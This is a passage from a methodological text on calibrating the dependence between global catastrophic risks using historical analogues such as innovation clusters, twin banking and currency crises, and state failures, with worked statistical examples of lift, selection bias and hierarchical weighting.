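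The group had most of the material for a proper test. It could have kept the 2013 scores, links and parameters fixed, coded the same 50 risks for 2013 to 2016, and compared the network with the disconnected model on those 48 months. But the test would have been weak. In the original period, the network's log-likelihood was higher by an average of about 0.03 per month. At that rate, the difference over four more years would have been about 1.4, making the new record only about four times as probable under the network as under the disconnected model.

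More than thirteen years have passed since the 2013 survey, so a second record could be as long as the first. If its coders did not know which risks the experts had linked, the record would avoid both the hindsight in the survey and much of the danger of biased coding. It would exclude the 2008 financial crisis but include the Covid-19 pandemic, so the analysis would need to allow for a common shock from the start.

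## Using past technology shocks and governance crises as a check

There are too few past cases to check the coupling between great-power war and a breakdown of international governance. But smaller events of a similar kind have happened many times. Banks and currencies have collapsed together, national governments have fallen during civil wars, and companies have launched several major technologies within a few years. Historical data on such events form an analogue record. In the stressed-period model, war and governance breakdown have a lift of 1.75. A modeller can check whether civil wars and the fall of national governments have gone together about that strongly.

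Comparing a model with past technology shocks and governance crises can reveal that its coupling strength is far too high or too low. The comparison is less useful for choosing between two plausible values, because the records contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, and the modeller still has to judge how closely a national crisis resembles a global one.

### The procedure

1. State the mechanism behind the coupling.
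2. Choose a record of events in which the same mechanism could operate.
3. Write down the definitions, the co-occurrence window and the results that would count against the model, all before looking at the data.
4. Estimate the lift. For repeated events of one kind, estimate how much more they bunch together than chance would produce.
5. Work out what the model predicts for the analogue events, and compare.
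6. Decide how much of the estimate carries over.

The mechanism has to be specific enough to rule out some historical records. Civil wars are a reasonable analogue if war breaks governance by using up money and trust, but a poor one if it does so by dividing the great powers that run international institutions, since those powers can stay on good terms while a smaller country has a civil war.

Fixing the definitions first matters because each extra definition is another chance to find a false link. An analyst who tries four definitions of a crisis with each of five time windows runs twenty tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would show a link between unrelated events 64% of the time. Tests on the same record overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

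The comparison in step 5 requires a conversion, because a lift measured on rare events can't be applied unchanged to common ones. Suppose two kinds of national crisis each occur in 5% of years and have a lift of 3, while the modelled events each have a probability of 0.20 over fifty years. If the odds ratio (the odds of one event when the other happens, divided by its odds when the other doesn't) stays the same, the lift falls to 2.0. If the correlation in the common factor model stays the same, it falls to 1.7. If a shared shock accounts for the same fraction of each event, it falls to 1.4. The modeller should choose the conversion that fits the mechanism and report that choice.

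### How much history the check needs

Suppose two events each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, and we have a hundred years of records. If the events are independent, they coincide in a given year with probability 0.0004, so the chance of seeing no joint year is 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or 0.96. If they coincide five times as often (a lift of 5), the yearly joint probability is 0.002 and the chance of seeing no joint year is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 0.82. A record with no joint year is therefore only 1.17 times as likely under independence. Someone who started with even odds between the two would then give independence a 54% chance.

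A record with exactly one joint year would be better evidence, since it is about 4.3 times as likely under a lift of 5 as under independence. But the conclusion would rest on one case, which would disappear if a coder dated one of the two events to the previous December.

Pooling countries helps greatly, at least in principle. Ninety countries over 23 years give 2,070 country-years. With the same 2% rates, the analyst would expect 0.8 joint years under independence and 4.1 with a lift of 5. A rule that rejects independence after three or more joint years would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect that lift 78% of the time. But detecting a lift of 1.75 equally often would require about 35,000 country-years, or 200 countries for 175 years.

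Countries are also not independent observations. In 1997–98, banking and currency crises struck Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea almost at once. A simple count would record four joint crises, although they were at least partly the same crisis. The formula for experts with correlated errors gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If outcomes in different countries have a correlation of only 0.056, ninety countries provide about as much information as fifteen independent ones. The analyst would then have to see two joint years to keep false alarms below 5%, and the chance of detecting a lift of 5 would drop from 78% to about 15%.

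This calculation should come before the search for data. If a lift of the size assumed in the model could not have been detected in the record, not finding one is no reason to lower the coupling.

### Do major innovations come in clusters?

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether basic innovations, the ones that open up new industries, cluster in time. The dispute, which Silverberg (2003) reviews in *Long Waves*, grew out of Joseph Schumpeter's theory that innovation drives the long swings of capitalist economies. Later economists tested the claim that unrelated radical innovations tend to arrive together, in clusters about fifty years apart. Silverberg doubts that Schumpeter held this view. Schumpeter described how one radical innovation can set off a swarm of imitations and improvements.

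A catastrophe modeller needs to distinguish clusters of related inventions from unrelated innovations that occur together. A cluster of inventions around the railway is one technology shock, though an analyst could mistakenly count it as many. Treating two separate technology shocks as dependent would be justified only if unrelated innovations tended to coincide.

Gerhard Mensch started the modern debate in 1975 by explaining the supposed clusters of innovations as a response to depressions. He argued that companies neglect radical ideas while existing products are profitable, and turn to them only when a depression leaves no better option. Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations, which fits his explanation because a company can delay launching a product but can't schedule its discovery. Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that his data came from case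 studies that were never intended as a representative sample and that covered inventions more than innovations. They found weaker clustering, mostly at the start of an economic upswing, after the depression had ended.

Alfred Kleinknecht, who supported Mensch, combined several lists and counted each innovation once for every list it appeared on. This gives famous innovations more weight, but it can also create apparent clusters. If every innovation appeared on two lists, the mean of the yearly counts would double and their variance would quadruple, so the series would look more clustered even though no dates had changed.

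The tests had problems too. Kleinknecht and Solomou compared average counts between periods using methods that assume normally distributed data, but yearly counts of zero, one or two innovations don't follow a normal distribution. They also took their periods from existing datings of the long waves. Silverberg and Lehnert argued that this may pick out periods when counts were high or low by chance.

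The right benchmark for unclustered events is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. A variance above the mean, known as overdispersion, indicates clustering. For a yearly count with mean m and variance v, the lift between two innovations in the same year is

1 + (v − m) / m²

With a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.1, for instance, the lift is 1.27.

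A rising trend also produces overdispersion, because early years have few innovations and later years have many. Silverberg and Lehnert found that the rate of innovation grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list. Removing this growth greatly reduced the overdispersion but did not eliminate it.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2000), in *Breaking the Waves*, built a new series from earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using its earliest date. They compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate varies at random, and allowed the trend in both to curve. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so some clustering appears to be real. But they found no regular period, and no sign that a year with many innovations raises the number in the next. They tested several precise versions of the clustering hypothesis, and the data supported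 only the weakest, overdispersion. They concluded that those who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

A later study of the same series, *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005), concluded more boldly that the data contain five cycles, of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The series covers 213 years, from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. De Groot and Franses fitted a Poisson model with a steady growth rate and a single cycle, tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years, and kept the five that fitted best. But when they put all five into one model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.11 and 0.34).

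The other p-values, from 0.0001 to 0.008, don't account for the search through 66 cycle lengths. If we multiply them by 66, a crude correction, only the 61-year cycle remains significant. The record covers only three and a half of these cycles, and the apparent cycle may reflect the curved trend that Silverberg and Verspagen found, which this model omits. The model also assumes no overdispersion beyond its cycles, which makes chance patterns look more significant than they are.

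The timing also doesn't consistently support Mensch. Low points in the economy's long wave coincided with low points in innovation from 1750 to 1850, but with high points in innovation from 1883 to 1970. De Groot and Franses say they have too few cycles to tell which pattern will prevail.

Silverberg and Verspagen's reading seems safer, and it implies very little coupling over a long window. If the rate of innovation varies randomly from year to year with no persistence, high and low years average out, so a lift of 1.27 within a single year shrinks to about 1.005 over fifty years. A modeller who wants several technology shocks to coincide in the same half-century therefore needs a reason other than this record, such as one technology making the next possible.

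Launch dates may also be the wrong dates to use, because a technology has to spread before it can disrupt anything. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovative activity had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same period, but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. An analyst who dates technology shocks by launch year and uses a five-year window would miss effects that take this long to appear.

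### Innovations and political crises

Even strong clustering among innovations would not show whether they coincide with wars or failures of government. Several theorists have argued that they do. Nikolai Kondratieff tried to explain wars, gold discoveries and inventions as parts of a single economic process. Carlota Perez argues that laws, institutions and labour relations adapt slowly to a new family of technologies, so its spread causes a severe crisis of adjustment before they fit it. This would be a plausible way for a technology shock to lead to governance breakdown.

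There is little statistical evidence for these theories. Political scientists have proposed cycles of war lasting 50 to 60 years and cycles of dominance by one great power lasting 100 to 150 years. Five centuries contain only three or four of the longest cycles. Anyone comparing the cycles with waves of innovation can also choose among several datings of each. Silverberg notes that the economic historian Charles Kindleberger doubted these theories. None of the innovation studies described above compares its yearly counts with a list of political crises.

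Comparing innovations with political crises would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. The innovation series ends in 1976 and the standard data on state failure begin in 1955. The 22-year overlap is shorter than most of the 20-to-30-year range of delays that Silverberg and Lehnert found. Lists of wars that go back further would give a longer overlap, but shared trends could then make independent events look dependent. In de Groot and Franses's model, the expected number of innovations grows by 1.05% a year, from about 0.3 a year to about 2.7. If recorded political crises grew at the same rate over the same period, perhaps only because record-keeping improved, the two would show a lift of about 1.4 even if they were independent within each year.

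For now, experts have to judge how strongly technology shocks and governance breakdown are coupled. History provides a mechanism for them to consider but no usable estimate of its strength.

### Banking and currency crises

Joint financial crises are much better documented. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1996) found that banking problems help predict a balance-of-payments crisis, but not the reverse. In a balance-of-payments crisis, a country runs short of foreign money and its currency comes under attack. The version in the *American Economic Review*, *The twin crises* (Reinhart and Kaminsky, 1999), adds that the fall of the currency then deepens the banking crisis in a vicious spiral.

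"The Twin Crises" (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1999) covers 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. The chance of a currency crisis within 24 months was 29% overall and 46% after the start of a banking crisis, or 1.6 times as high. The chance of a banking crisis was 10% overall and 8% after a currency crisis, or 0.8 times as high. Unlike lift, these ratios can differ by direction, because each is based only on what happened after one type of crisis.

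In a model with time steps, an arrow from banking crises to currency crises would reproduce this pattern. Economists have proposed mechanisms for this link. For example, a government might print money to rescue its banks until people lose trust in the exchange rate. But a common cause could produce the same order. Financial liberalisation can fuel a lending boom that weakens both the banks and the currency, and Kaminsky and Reinhart accept that which fails first may then depend on circumstances.

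Studies limited to countries with many crises can't show how those countries differ from calmer ones. *Banking and Currency Crises* (Glick and Hutchison, 1999) therefore covers 90 industrial and developing countries from 1975 to 1997, including many periods without a crisis. It counts a currency crisis when an index of exchange-rate falls and reserve losses rises more than two standard deviations above the country's own average. It takes banking crises from existing lists, which use signs such as bank runs, large-scale nationalisation and rescues costing at least 2% of GDP.

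They found that joint banking and currency crises were concentrated in emerging markets with liberalised financial systems. In those markets, the link between the two remained strong after they controlled for economic conditions and for the possibility that each type of crisis caused the other. Banking crises were a significant early sign of currency crises only in emerging markets. A modeller who used one average lift from all 90 countries would overstate the link in some countries and understate it in others.

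Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia of the International Monetary Fund maintain a larger database. Its 2008 edition lists 124 systemic banking crises and 208 currency crises between 1970 and 2007. For 42 of the banking crises (34%), a currency crisis began within a year before or after. If the database covered 160 countries throughout, a random three-year window in one country would contain a currency crisis about 10% of the time, so the lift would be a little over 3. The 2008 edition also lists ten triple crises, in which the government also defaulted on or restructured its debt. Records of triples are valuable because the probabilities of pairs leave the probability of all three events occurring together very uncertain.

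The lift of 3 from the larger database and Kaminsky and Reinhart's 1.6 are less contradictory than they look, because currency crises were so common in Kaminsky and Reinhart's 20 countries that the lift there could not exceed about 3.4. The odds ratios still differ, at about 4.6 for the larger database and 2 for Kaminsky and Reinhart. Some of that gap probably arises because the larger database pools fragile and stable countries.

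These records can help estimate how strongly failures are linked when they spread through shared debts and a loss of confidence. They provide a sensible range for the dependence between a global financial collapse and a wave of government defaults in a model, but they contain nothing comparable to an engineered pandemic.

### State failures and older crises

National political crises are a closer analogue for war and governance breakdown. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the US government brought together in 1994, has recorded revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and collapses of government since 1955. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues used the data to build a model that distinguished stable countries from those two years away from instability, with more than 80% accuracy. The type of government was the strongest predictor. The same few variables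 predicted both civil wars and nonviolent reversals of democracy, which suggests that the two share causes.

Shared risk factors of that quality could produce a substantial lift even if nothing else linked the events. Suppose that civil war and the collapse of a government each begin in 2% of countries a year. Suppose also that, for each event, the same high-risk group contains 80% of the countries about to suffer it and 20% of the rest. Countries in the group then have a 7.5% annual chance of each event, and other countries about 0.5%. Even if the events are independent within each group, the lift across all countries is about 3.

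But this lift comes from permanent differences between countries. A global model covers only one world, so a permanent weakness belongs in its marginal probabilities. To learn about a global coupling, the analyst should compare the same country in different years and check whether a civil war raises the chance of collapse above that country's usual level. The task force also merges crises that overlap or follow each other closely into one episode, so the analyst has to go back to the separate events to measure coupling.

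Seshat, a databank of past societies, goes much further back. In 2023, Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and colleagues described a collection of more than 150 historical crises and stressed that societies under similar environmental pressure had very different outcomes. This is a reason to doubt that a single strength of dependence can link natural disasters to political collapse. A table of conditional probabilities, with separate entries for resilient and fragile societies, would fit these outcomes better.

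| Record | Coupling it can inform | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic innovations | Technology shocks with each other | Disruption comes decades after launch |
| Banking and currency crises | Failures that spread through shared debts | One wave hits many countries |
| State failures since 1955 | War with governance breakdown | Fragile countries have more of both |
| Seshat's historical crises | Environmental shocks with governance breakdown | No calm periods for comparison |

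### Famous crises and missing calm years

The last obstacle in the table can be a bigger problem than a small sample. If two kinds of crisis are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring in a given country-year, then 2,000 country-years will include, on average, 5 with both crises, 95 with only the first, 95 with only the second, and 1,805 with neither.

Suppose a historian's list includes every double crisis, because double crises are famous, but only 40% of the single ones. The list has 5 double crises and 38 single crises of each kind. An analyst who treats every unlisted country-year as calm will calculate a lift of 5.4, although the true value is 1.

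Now suppose the list is complete but the analyst studies only the 195 country-years with a crisis. The estimated lift is 0.10, so the two crises seem almost mutually exclusive. This is because most years with either crisis lack the other, and the sample omits the calm years, which would show that each crisis is also rare when the other is absent.

The same world can therefore appear to have strong positive or strong negative dependence, depending on how someone compiled the list. An analyst can avoid both errors by starting from a fixed set of countries and years and coding every country-year, including the uneventful ones. A collection that contains only crises, such as Seshat's, can still show how crises unfold and which consequences occur together, but analysts can't calculate a lift from it.

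### A changing world

The dependence between two types of event can also change over the period the data cover. In Kaminsky and Reinhart's sample, only 1 of the 26 currency crises in the 1970s accompanied a banking crisis, compared with 18 of the 50 from 1980 to 1995. The share rose from 4% to 36% as many countries opened their financial systems. The average over the whole period, 25%, is too high for the 1970s and too low for the later years.

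An analyst who expects the world to become more connected might use only the later years, but this discards a third of the currency crises and assumes that the change will neither continue nor reverse. The analyst could instead let the coupling depend on a measure of openness, as Glick and Hutchison's results suggest it should, and state the level of openness expected over the next fifty years so that a reader who disagrees can change it.

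Connections between countries can weaken the dependence between events as well as strengthen it. A country with foreign trade can import food after a failed harvest, which weakens the link between drought and unrest at home but exposes the country to failed harvests elsewhere. Which effect matters depends on the mechanism, and this is another reason to write the mechanism down first.

### From moderate events to extreme ones

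Almost every event in these records is far milder than the events in the model, so the records provide little evidence about tail dependence. Analysts can look for a trend by raising the threshold for a crisis and recalculating the probability of one crisis given the other, but the data run out quickly. Kaminsky and Reinhart used a threshold of three standard deviations, while Glick and Hutchison used two. If the currency index followed a normal distribution, only about one in seventeen of the months above the lower threshold would also exceed the higher one. Real currencies have more extreme months than a normal distribution predicts, but joint crises still become scarce at the high thresholds most relevant to tail dependence.

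A threshold based on each country's own history might count a move as a crisis for a very stable currency but not for a turbulent one, so the most extreme months by this measure need not be the most harmful. Glick and Hutchison also tried counting any sudden monthly fall of more than 15%, along with some smaller ones, and their results did not change.

The larger worry is that the mechanism changes with scale. A country in crisis can borrow abroad, and its people can flee to neighbouring states. Neither is possible when the whole world is in crisis, so national records probably understate how easily one global catastrophe could lead to another. Scale could also have the opposite effect, since governments that quarrelled through several small dangers might cooperate against a great one.

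Silverberg describes simulations that represent possible technologies as a network in which discoveries build on neighbouring ones. In these simulations, more radical innovations cluster more strongly, which is consistent with patent counts being smoother than counts of major innovations. If the model is right, data on minor inventions would understate how much major ones cluster.

Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, treats software subscriptions with usage limits as a form of insurance and considers shocks that would hit all customers at once. For example, an AI model might get worse and use more computing per task, or attackers might spread malicious instructions through many customers' tools. Gomes finds no loss data from which to estimate the tail dependence directly, and describes calibration from analogues (cloud outages, attacks on shared software components or faulty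 model releases) as "the only path".

That goes too far, since experts can also judge how likely a single fault is to reach every customer. The analogues Gomes suggests do share the mechanism, because one outage at a cloud provider affects all its users. But Gomes doesn't estimate anything from them, and an outage reduces usage while the shocks in question increase it. The analogues might therefore help estimate the probability that a fault reaches everyone, but not the size of the losses.

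### How much of the estimate to keep

Suppose the experts' lift for war and governance breakdown is 1.75, and an analogue record gives 2.5 after conversion to the right marginals. The modeller could ignore the record or adopt its figure outright, but both choices are extreme. A hierarchical model treats the two couplings as related but different, and estimates how far apart such couplings tend to be. It works with the logarithm of the lift, so that doubling and halving count as equal changes. The weight on the analogue is

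s² / (s² + e² + d²)

where s is the standard deviation of the experts' uncertainty, e is the sampling error in the record, and d is how much the true coupling typically differs between the analogue and the target.

With illustrative values of 0.4 for s, 0.3 for e and 0.5 for d, the weight is 0.32 and the combined lift is 1.96. An infinitely long record would reduce e to zero, but would raise the weight only to 0.39 and the lift to 2.01. Once a record is reasonably long, the modeller would gain more from finding a closer analogue than from collecting more data on the same one.

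If there are several analogues, the spread of their lifts gives an estimate of d. This assumes that the global coupling belongs to the same family as the analogues, which is doubtful because a global crisis leaves no one outside to help. So d should probably be larger than the spread. The formula also assumes that the experts have not already used the record. If a panel arrived at 1.75 by thinking about failed states, the formula would count the same evidence twice.

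A simpler method is to discount the analogue by raising its lift to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 reduces a lift of 2.5 to 1.58, and a power of 0 gives 1, or independence. Discounting moves the estimate towards independence, while the hierarchical model moves it towards the experts' judgement. In this example, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.75. Discounting makes sense only if the modeller would assume independence without the record, and most modellers have a better starting point by this stage.

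A recent forecasting method uses almost the same discount for a different purpose. In *Event Signature Transfer*, Sridhar, Jain and colleagues (2026) use the effect of a past event, such as the rise in petrol prices after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, to adjust a forecast for a similar one, such as Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They estimate the trend and seasonal pattern from the data before the old event, subtract them, and add what remains to the new forecast with a chosen strength, delay and duration. They use a logarithmic scale for prices, so a strength of 0.5 halves the logarithm of the change, just as raising a lift to the power 0.5 halves the logarithm of the lift.

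In forecasts for American refineries after Hurricane Harvey, copying the raw data from Hurricane Ike in 2008 increased the error by 140%, while subtracting the background and transferring only Ike's effect reduced it by 70%. The equivalent step for catastrophes is to remove trends and permanent differences between countries before estimating a lift.

Across twelve past episodes, the method reduced one forecasting model's error by between 22% and 89%. But Sridhar and colleagues chose the settings by hand, already knowing the outcomes. The results therefore show that the method can reproduce an event's effect, but not whether anyone could have picked the right settings beforehand. The researchers also state that the method builds a scenario without estimating its likelihood. It could help describe how a governance breakdown might affect trade after a war, but it can't be used to estimate how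 often wars and governance breakdowns coincide.

They warn that their method transfers a mismatched analogue "with full confidence", because the uncertainty bands around the new forecast leave out any doubt about whether the old event was a good match. In the hierarchical model, d represents that doubt. Setting d to zero in the example above would double the weight on the analogue, from 0.32 to 0.64, without any new evidence.
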